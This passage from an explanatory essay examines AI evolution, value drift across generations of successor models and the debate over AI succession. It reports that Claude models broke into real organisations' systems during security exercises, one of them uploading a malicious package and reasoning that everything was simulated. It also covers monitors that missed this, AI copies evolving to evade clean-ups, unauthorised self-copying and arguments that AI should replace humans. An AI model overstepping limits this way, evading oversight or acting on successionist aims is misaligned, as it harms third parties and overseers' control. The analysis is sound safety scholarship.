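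Researchers have not agreed on the cause. Some think that training strengthens a villainous persona the model had already learned from human writing. Others attribute the problem to what the examples imply about the speaker's intentions, or to properties of the training process. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than in one narrow field. The available remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Some hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data.

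This means that a small mistake in one part of the training can affect the AI's values much more broadly. The effects of good examples might spread through the same connections. Sonnet 5's success with only about 2,000 examples gives this idea some support, but research on emergent misalignment has mostly studied how bad behaviour spreads.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which, unlike in laboratory experiments, nobody had deliberately damaged a model. Four Claude models had each been doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

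The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that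 the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing its task and had been reckless.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack, because the company shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded after long testing that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised it wasn't, but in most reruns it carried on.

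These cases show a partial failure to pass on values. The developers wanted models that worked persistently and took care not to harm outsiders, and the models seem to have learned the persistence better than the care. The cases are poor examples of an AI with alien aims, because Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. The developers could also still read the models' reasoning and rerun their decisions.

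Tests before release missed the problem because none combined mixed signals about reality with a task that had no permitted solution. People can test only for failures they think of, and, like the ants in Conitzer's stories, they may lack concepts for some of the failures that matter most.

Anthropic could work on this failure once it knew about it. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave with real systems. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it.

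### Values over a chain of successors

So far people have trained each model, with growing help from earlier ones. Suppose instead that each AI builds the next, and that each step keeps a share *r* of some human value. After *n* steps the share that remains is

*r*ⁿ

| Share kept at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

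A loss too small to notice in one generation can, if repeated, remove most of a value over a hundred generations. On values, the most favourable reading of the ancestor comparison is that humans might shape the first successor well and still have little influence on the hundredth.

The calculation treats a value as a uniform quantity, but real values are less uniform. A model that has lost 1% of its honesty might lie at random once in a hundred answers, or it might lie only when someone asks whether its successor is safe, which would be far worse. None of the experiments above measures *r*, and a PGR of 0.97 does not mean that 97% of anyone's values were passed on.

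The formula also assumes that nobody repairs the losses. Suppose that *r* is 99% and that after every step a checker restores a tenth of what it finds missing. If the checker compares each AI only with the one before it, it can restore only a tenth of the latest loss. Each step then keeps 99.1%, and about 40% remains after 100 steps, only slightly more than the 37% that would remain without checking.

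If the checker compares each AI with the original human value, it can also restore what earlier steps lost. The share then settles at a level where repairs balance new losses:

*c* / (1 − (1 − *c*)*r*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the missing value that the checker restores. With *c* at 10% and *r* at 99%, this is about 92%, and it stays there however long the chain gets. Even a fairly weak check can therefore prevent unlimited drift, as long as it uses the original standard and still works on the hundredth system. People would have to keep a reliable record of what they wanted, and whoever or whatever compared the latest AI with that record would have to understand both.

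Values would drift further if the errors at each step resembled one another. If each step shifts a value by one unit in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and after 100 steps the value will typically be about 10 units from where it began. If every step shifts it the same way, it will be 100 units away. A checker that shares the fault also won't catch it, so *c* is zero for that fault.

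There are already signs of such shared errors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Wen and colleagues' nine agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas when they were not assigned different starting points. In Anthropic's later project, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for reducing flattery used the same published technique. A hundred AI checkers may therefore be worth much less than a hundred independent opinions, especially if they are copies of the model they are checking.

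### How close AI is to building its successors

Humans are still involved in building new AI systems. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI.

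AI contributed mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, The Decoder reports, but writing code is only part of the work. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates are hard to interpret, since the company's overall progress had only doubled. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

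METR expected fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot easily check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said publishing that evidence could show other companies how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

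The speed of the chain matters because faults take time to find and correct. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If each counted as a step in the chain, ten steps would take about a year. One of the four security incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after training several newer models. If AI systems ran the chain themselves, a fault that went unnoticed for seven months could shape several generations, including the systems responsible for finding it.

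People could slow the chain down to leave more time for checking. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. METR's estimate of doubled progress is for October, the following month.

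## Blind selection, breeding and the making of AI systems

Nobody chose which descendants of the single-celled ancestor would survive. A process without foresight produced humans, which is one reason even a skilled observer could not have predicted them. Dogs and wheat changed differently because people chose which ones would reproduce. The comparison with the ancestor is stronger if AI changes more like wild species than like dogs and wheat.

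### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection doesn't require cells or DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Heredity: new members tend to resemble the ones they came from.
3. Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more copies than others.

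AI models vary because companies train them on different data and for different purposes, and because people make altered versions of models whose parameters anyone can download. Copies of a single model running at the same time add little variation, since they share the same parameters, though they can come to differ if each keeps its own memory.

AI models also have a form of heredity. Developers often make a new version by modifying an old one. Hendrycks points out that even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, and can pick up quirks from it.

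Reproduction is harder to define. A model's offspring might be the copies running at a given moment, the altered versions other people make, or the later models its developer builds from it. These measures can give different results, since a company may run a popular model on thousands of machines and then retire it without building anything on it. Hendrycks avoids the problem by counting any way a system's information spreads, including imitation by competitors. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, arguing that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce. On either view, some AI systems spread more than others, partly because of what they can do.

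Current models therefore meet the conditions, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also concludes. But so do car designs, legal systems and musical genres, which Hendrycks lists as examples. He thinks AI is more dangerous than these because it can act in the world and compete with people. Any danger depends on what AI systems can do and which of them spread, since meeting the three conditions is not alarming in itself.

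### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in a parent and *w* is the number of offspring it has. A bar marks an average over all parents, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent's offspring and the parent.

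The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. E(*w* Δ*z*) measures transmission as an average that gives more weight to parents with more offspring. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes selection as the change that arises because parents have different numbers of offspring, and transmission as the change that arises because offspring do not perfectly resemble their parents.

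Suppose that two AI systems are equally common and that someone can score their obedience from 0 to 1.

| | System A | System B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience of the original | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Number of copies it leaves | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Obedience of each copy, without retraining | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Obedience of each copy, with retraining | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The average of obedience times copies is (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) / 2 = 1.0, and the product of the two averages is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the covariance is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Dividing by the average number of copies, 2, gives a change of −0.1, so selection alone lowers average obedience from 0.6 to 0.5.

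Now suppose the developer retrains every copy and adds 0.2 to its obedience. The transmission term is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, and dividing it by 2 gives a change of +0.2. Average obedience rises to 0.7, although the less obedient system spread three times as fast.

Deliberate design enters through transmission. A traditional plant breeder can choose which plants to sow but can't rewrite the seeds, whereas an AI developer can both choose among models and rewrite them. In nature, by contrast, selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it, according to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011).

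Retraining helps only if it reaches the existing copies. If the developer can retrain System A's single copy but not System B's three, average obedience ends at 0.55, lower than it began. This could easily happen with models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them.

The equation is a method of accounting, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* acknowledges that it does not predict what the next generation will be like. The equation also doesn't distinguish causes of copying. System B might have left three copies because customers preferred it, because a general ordered them, or because it copied itself onto other people's computers. The covariance is the same in all three cases, but people are not equally able to stop the spread, and the dispute about AI evolution is largely about that difference.

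### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the main influence on what AI is like. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour does not require intention. A lion that kills another male's cubs knows nothing about genetics, but his genes spread because the cubs' mother becomes ready to mate sooner.

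His argument starts from competition between companies and between states. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another only tells its AI not to get caught. The AI with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other firms will copy it. Firms also gain by letting AI make more decisions, since human supervision is slow and seems unnecessary after months without a mistake. Eventually AI systems help design their successors. Generations could then last minutes, so selection would have plenty of time to act within a human lifetime.

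Animals cooperate mostly with relatives or with partners who can repay them. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of cooperation would protect people from AI that had little in common with them and no longer needed their help.

He answers the objection that people choose which AI systems to build by arguing that competition leaves them little choice. If a manager must adopt the most effective system or lose the business, the market determines the selection, whatever the manager would prefer. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and says that on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

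He is right that competition can push companies into choices that none of them would make alone. But he defines selfishness very broadly. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves a person without a job, which an honest and carefully supervised accounting program could do. By this definition, it is almost a truism that selection favours selfish AI, because whatever spreads must behave in ways that help it spread. Whether successful systems will also deceive people or seek power depends on what buyers, governments and other users reward.

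### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but consider them a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolving populations occupy a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, ranging from clear examples of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Marginal cases include empires, which compete and grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not vary.

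On several dimensions AI development looks marginal too.

| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Largely deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | Mainly from one or two parents, though microbes often exchange genes | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
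| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most, and they compare AI with domestic animals. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. They call an animal feral if it regains control of its reproduction, which is a narrower use of the word than Roden's.

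Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then predicts traits typical only of blind selection. The criticism is fair, though Hendrycks could still show that competition rewards selfish AI. He would need evidence about the competition itself, because meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to show this.

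A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Both would count as domesticated in this sense because people would control their reproduction.

Competition can also make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers want to survive the flight. The bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers are both the customers and the people at risk. During security exercises, Claude models broke into the systems of organisations that were not taking part, and those organisations bore the harm. Customers' preferences offer less protection in such cases, so more depends on regulation and liability, which Boudry and Friederich also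 credit for the safety of flying.

An intelligent system might hide its selfish traits from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish. An explanation based on natural selection would have to show how selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But evasion can evolve without a selfish motive. The simple programs in Charles Ofria's experiment had no motives, and they still evolved to pause during his tests. Those programs copied themselves, however, so the experiment lies between breeding and blind selection.

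Boudry and Friederich would no longer call AI systems domesticated if the systems took over their own improvement. But they see no reason to think the process would be blind, since the systems could plan their own changes. They suggest that natural selection may matter less as intelligence grows. Even if they are right, an AI that chose its own changes might not choose the ones people want.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

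In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard for success and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

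Ecosystem scenarios already exist in sealed-off research software such as Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites that live off other parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish copying reliably leads to cheating and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

They fear that breeding AI could turn into an ecosystem scenario. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, explains why they find the history of domestication less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, such as higher milk yield. AI developers select for intelligence, and superior intelligence is a large part of how people control cows.

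Attempts to control reproduction can also favour whatever escapes them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million rogue copies of an AI are running, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders, whose share of the population rises from 0.1% to about 5%. After a second clean-up, only about 350 copies remain, but 71% of them are good hiders. If these survivors multiply, the next clean-up will remove a much smaller share of the population.

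AI could also evolve faster than living things. It can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his skill. An AI might also find useful code on the internet and add it to itself, which Open Forum compares to bacteria taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. None of this requires AI to be cleverer than people, just as the rabies virus does not need a brain to change the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

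Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a new major transition, a "Life 2.0". Their use of "major transition" includes changes in how evolving things store and pass on information. Open Forum notes that some trends in AI resemble earlier transitions: systems are becoming larger and more complex, and teams of AI agents are making it less clear what counts as a single AI. But it points out that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so these trends are not yet evidence of a major transition.

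### Boudry's commentary and the authors' reply

Boudry criticised the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, and PNAS published a short commentary by him in July. He made the argument at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but denies that current research is close to it.

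One of Boudry's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues presented as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which include fixing bugs in software, and that an agent's scores largely determine whether it has offspring. He is right that this is breeding, even though a machine carries out most of the steps.

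Müller and colleagues also argue that when thousands of users copy and alter freely available models, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of breeders with no common plan. He expects breeders with different aims to produce different kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. But people with different aims can reward the same trait; a fraudster and a bored teenager, for example, may both prefer a model that gets past safety filters.

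Boudry would still call this breeding, because the harm comes from what people want. He compares it with tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. A regulator needs to know where the harm comes from to decide whom to pursue, but the cigarettes do smokers the same harm either way.

Boudry responds to the worry about intelligence by pointing to chess programs. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far surpass every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because escaping human control would not help a program win at chess but can help an agent finish a task on a network of real computers. The models in the 2026 security incidents did harm by persisting with a task of this kind. Newer models behave better in simulation, which partly supports Boudry's claim that companies correct such faults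 in later versions.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, much as a breeder judges an animal's appearance and temperament. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

In the essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders selected outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, and dogs did not become feral as a result.

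The history of dogs shows that people can select deliberately without understanding the mechanism, so the difficulty of understanding AI is no reason to expect selfishness. But this example does not resolve the problem of rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times daily.

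A dog breeder could miss rare faults without causing widespread harm, because a savage dog can only bite people nearby. Breeders also had years to watch each animal, and a dog cannot work out which behaviour a breeder is testing for. But breeding can still go wrong unexpectedly. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Unlike dog breeders, AI developers can read a model's reasoning and rerun its decisions. This helps them explain a failure they have already found, but they still can't be sure they have found every kind of failure.

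The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that deception in biology serves the deceiver's reproduction, as when a moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring. He argues that a language model's future does not depend on whether it fools its users. In his view, models only appear to deceive, because they learned from the writing of people who do.

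This is more convincing for a model already in use than for one in training, because a misleading answer during training can win a high rating and so affect what survives. Also, someone who loses money because of a model's false statement loses just as much whether or not the model gained from it.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, in the milder form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also kill people. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and that countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots ignored the greater number of clots caused by COVID. But he allows that an irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment, and he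 largely agrees with Müller and colleagues on the most urgent practical question, supporting a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### AI that reproduces without supervision

Everyone in this exchange accepts that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves, varied, and competed for many generations without human supervision. Selection would favour systems that resisted removal and took computing power from other uses, even if none of them were hostile to people. Hendrycks thinks competition is already pushing AI in this direction. Müller and colleagues think the transition may be close, and Boudry thinks it is much further away.

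Researchers have reported that current AI systems can copy themselves in experiments. The *Reply to Boudry* cites one report of copying without an explicit instruction and another of unauthorised copying. It acknowledges that these abilities did not evolve, but argues that they make an ecosystem scenario possible. For selection to act on the copies, they must also differ in ways that later copies inherit and that affect how well they spread.

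*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The biologist who recalls the meeting thought this impossible unless computers learned to replicate completely without human help and kept getting better at it. Software that copies itself meets only part of this condition, because it still needs chips and electricity that people provide.

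If AI did go feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race rather than the end of humanity. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep much of the temperament people bred into them, so feral AI might also begin fairly tame.

The comparison with parasites works only while AI depends on people. A parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live, but a competitor that doesn't need a host has no such limit. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large Ice Age animals to extinction. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on humanity's side, whereas the mammoths had no such ally against humans. That defence requires AI systems that people can trust when the stakes are high, and developers don't yet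 know how to guarantee that trustworthiness.

Feral AI would also come closest to repeating the history that led from cells to humans, because nobody would choose which systems survived, though it would begin with abilities that people had given it and might plan some of its own changes. Today people decide which models to build, release and retire, so AI development is much more like breeding. But breeders don't control the distant future either. The people who first kept tame wolves could probably predict roughly what the next litter would be like, but not that later descendants would include dachshunds.

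### Measurable thresholds

The difference between a breeder and an ecosystem scenario is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell when one is becoming the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties of any system built from AI agents:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without supervision;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
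- whether it can change these, for example by rewriting its instructions or retraining itself;
- whether anything, such as test scores, popularity or success at evading controls, decides which versions last;
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's own procedures.

Under one proposal, assessors would ask whether a system could become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Developers of high-impact systems would record how each version descends from earlier ones, much as a kennel club keeps pedigrees. They could not release a system that could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and they would have to be able to revoke any version.

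Many useful agents already have most of these properties. Rana and Singh describe one that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. An agent that also has a browser and a performance target lacks little except the ability to multiply, so controlling that ability is very important. The proposal gives some firm rules, such as the ban on self-deployment, but doesn't specify how much memory or self-modification is too much.

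It would also be hard to apply to models that people can already download. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", because partial control favours whatever escapes it. Although a company can keep a pedigree for the versions it makes, nobody keeps one for copies that other people alter at home.

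## Whether humans should accept being succeeded

Proposals to control how AI reproduces take for granted that people want to stay in charge. Some people think humans should make way for a successor instead, and some of them would accept human extinction as the price. The ancestor comparison gives them an argument:

1. It was good that nothing stopped the single-celled ancestor's line from leading to humans.
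2. A successor could be as much better than humans as humans are than that ancestor.
3. If it was good that nothing stopped the first change, humans should not stop the second.

### Who welcomes a successor

Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that successionists think AI could become morally superior to people, so it would be wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, disagreed at their "Worthy Successor" symposium, saying he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

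Nobody seems to have counted the people who think humans should accept being succeeded by AI. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that he used to hold this view and that its supporters are still few but growing in number. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow because many people in Silicon Valley reject an AI successor but hope that a transformed version of themselves, merged with machines or copied into computers, will replace the biological species.

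Some public statements are hard to classify. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, though Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans.

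Richard Sutton has a more developed position. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he gives four steps towards the conclusion that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
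4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AIs or humans augmented with AI. Sutton accepts that the result could be good or bad, but he encourages people to be proud of it anyway. He used to put this more bluntly. *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, by Garrison Lovely, quotes him saying that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton says biological extinction is not the point, because human understanding and consciousness can go on without "meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied in the same article that people like Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime.

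Daniel Faggella, who organised the symposium, bases his argument more on value than on inevitability. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports on his idea of a "worthy successor", a being more capable and intelligent than humanity. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it. On this view, it would be a mistake to let the flame die for the sake of one torch. As Shapiro understands him, humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

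### Whether being glad is evidence

The argument starts with people being glad that evolution led to them. A woman whose grandparents met while fleeing a war may be glad they met. That doesn't mean she thinks the war was good, let alone that she wants someone to start another.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of reasoning in 2009, using the example of a teenager who is thinking of having a baby. The teenager can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman argues that this does not show she should go ahead, because her gladness would come from an attachment she has not yet formed. The inference is weaker still in the ancestor comparison, because those who are glad are the descendants, not the ancestor they replaced.

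The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally, in his essays on otherness and control, that nearly every being is glad that the process that created it did not produce beings with different values. If people accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad too. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the earlier generation would approve if it understood the change and thought it over. Perhaps someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, its abolition was good by his standards as well as ours. We cannot apply this test to a single-celled ancestor, because it cannot think.

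A successionist can answer that the change from cell to human was good because human life contains friendship, music and understanding, which a cell's life lacks, whether or not anyone is glad of the change. Bertrand Russell was right that the philosopher, not the protozoon, tells us that the change was an advance, but the philosopher can have an interest in that conclusion and still be correct. This answer defends the first premise but weakens the second. If friendship and understanding made the change good, a successor must have them, or something as valuable, for the next change to be good too, and the distance between a cell and a human is no evidence that it will.

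A good result also does not show that anyone had reason to allow it beforehand. Someone who bets their savings on a horse and wins has still made a foolish bet. Even an intelligent observer of the ancestor would have had little evidence that its line would lead to anything as good as human life. In an online exchange about humanity's distant future, one writer pointed out that most mutations are harmful and that most new species die out within about a million years. We hear about the line that led to humans because humans are here to describe it.

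Some successionists might accept bad odds because they care only about expected total value. If a good successor would be worth 10,000 times as much as a future with humans in charge, and a bad one would be worth nothing, then a 1% chance of the good one would be worth 100 human futures. But the same calculation is also a reason to wait. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that someone who wants the greatest total value should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. By this reasoning, if a century of research would raise the chance of a good successor from 1% to 2%, they should wait the century. The gamble looks worse still if a bad successor might fill the universe with suffering.

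The ancestor also had no preferences about its descendants, so nobody could have wronged it by letting them replace it. This difference is critical to the moral argument, because living people have plans, and many have children whom they expect to grow up and have children of their own. Similarly, a company could build a beautiful city on bare rock without wronging anyone, but if it demolished an inhabited village to build the same city, the villagers would have a complaint however beautiful the city was.

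Successionists can say that the benefits outweigh the complaint, or that nobody needs to suffer a loss. Sutton tells Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary. That concession makes the decision depend on what people want, and the history of cells has no bearing on what they want.

### Whether later means better

Sutton sees AI as the latest stage of cosmic history: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now creating designed entities. He says plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand AI because they designed it. His claim doesn't describe current language models well, since people designed the training method but still cannot explain most of how the resulting models work.

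Even if the story is accurate, coming later does not make something better. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, but nobody supposes that a universe of dead stars will be better because it comes later. The transmissible cancer of dogs is likewise more recent than dogs, but that does not make it an improvement on them.

Sutton describes his outlook as taking "the point of view of the universe". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who made that phrase famous in the nineteenth century, meant that from this viewpoint one individual's good matters no more than another's. In that sense, the viewpoint gives Sutton a reason to count the interests of future AIs, if they have any, but it also requires him to count the interests of eight billion people.

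Others look for a direction in physics. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a statement of principles from effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. Its supporters claim that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and they aim to help this along. But the fact that something tends to happen is not a reason to help it happen. Human bodies tend to decay, and doctors try to slow the decay. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory for decades, argued in 1893 that society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not imitating it.

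The claim that succession is inevitable is more serious. The split over Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown supports Sutton's first step, that humanity does not act as one. Still, countries have agreed on narrower limits without a world government. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Replacing those chemicals was much cheaper than giving up powerful AI would be, so the precedent offers only modest hope.

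The fourth step is weaker than it looks. The smartest people in a country rarely run it, partly because they want different things and do not act as a group. AIs might not act as a group either. But people differ from one another far less than a superintelligence might differ from all of them, so it would be unwise to rely on this.

Even if all four steps are correct, it does not follow that people should stop resisting succession. Everyone will die eventually, but people still have reason to avoid dying early. Succession could come in 20 years or in 20,000, with or without human survivors, and people may be able to influence both the timing and the outcome. Faggella's interview *Richard Sutton* has the subtitle "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", and Sutton similarly tells Patel that most people have no say in who controls nuclear weapons. He is right, but people who noticed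 this during the Cold War did not generally conclude that they should be relaxed about nuclear war.

Sutton also says that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as something foreign. If it is a choice, kinship cannot be a fact that obliges anyone to step aside. Patel adds that kinship would not be a sufficient reason to do so, because the Nazis were human, and someone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not want to hand power to them.

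### Hanson's argument from descendants

Robin Hanson thinks humans and AIs are in fact kin. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that people who fear future AIs are treating descendants as rivals. Human-level AIs do not yet exist, so they are not current rivals. Their makers are giving them human culture, including humour, friendship, law and democracy, and they will pass much of it on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

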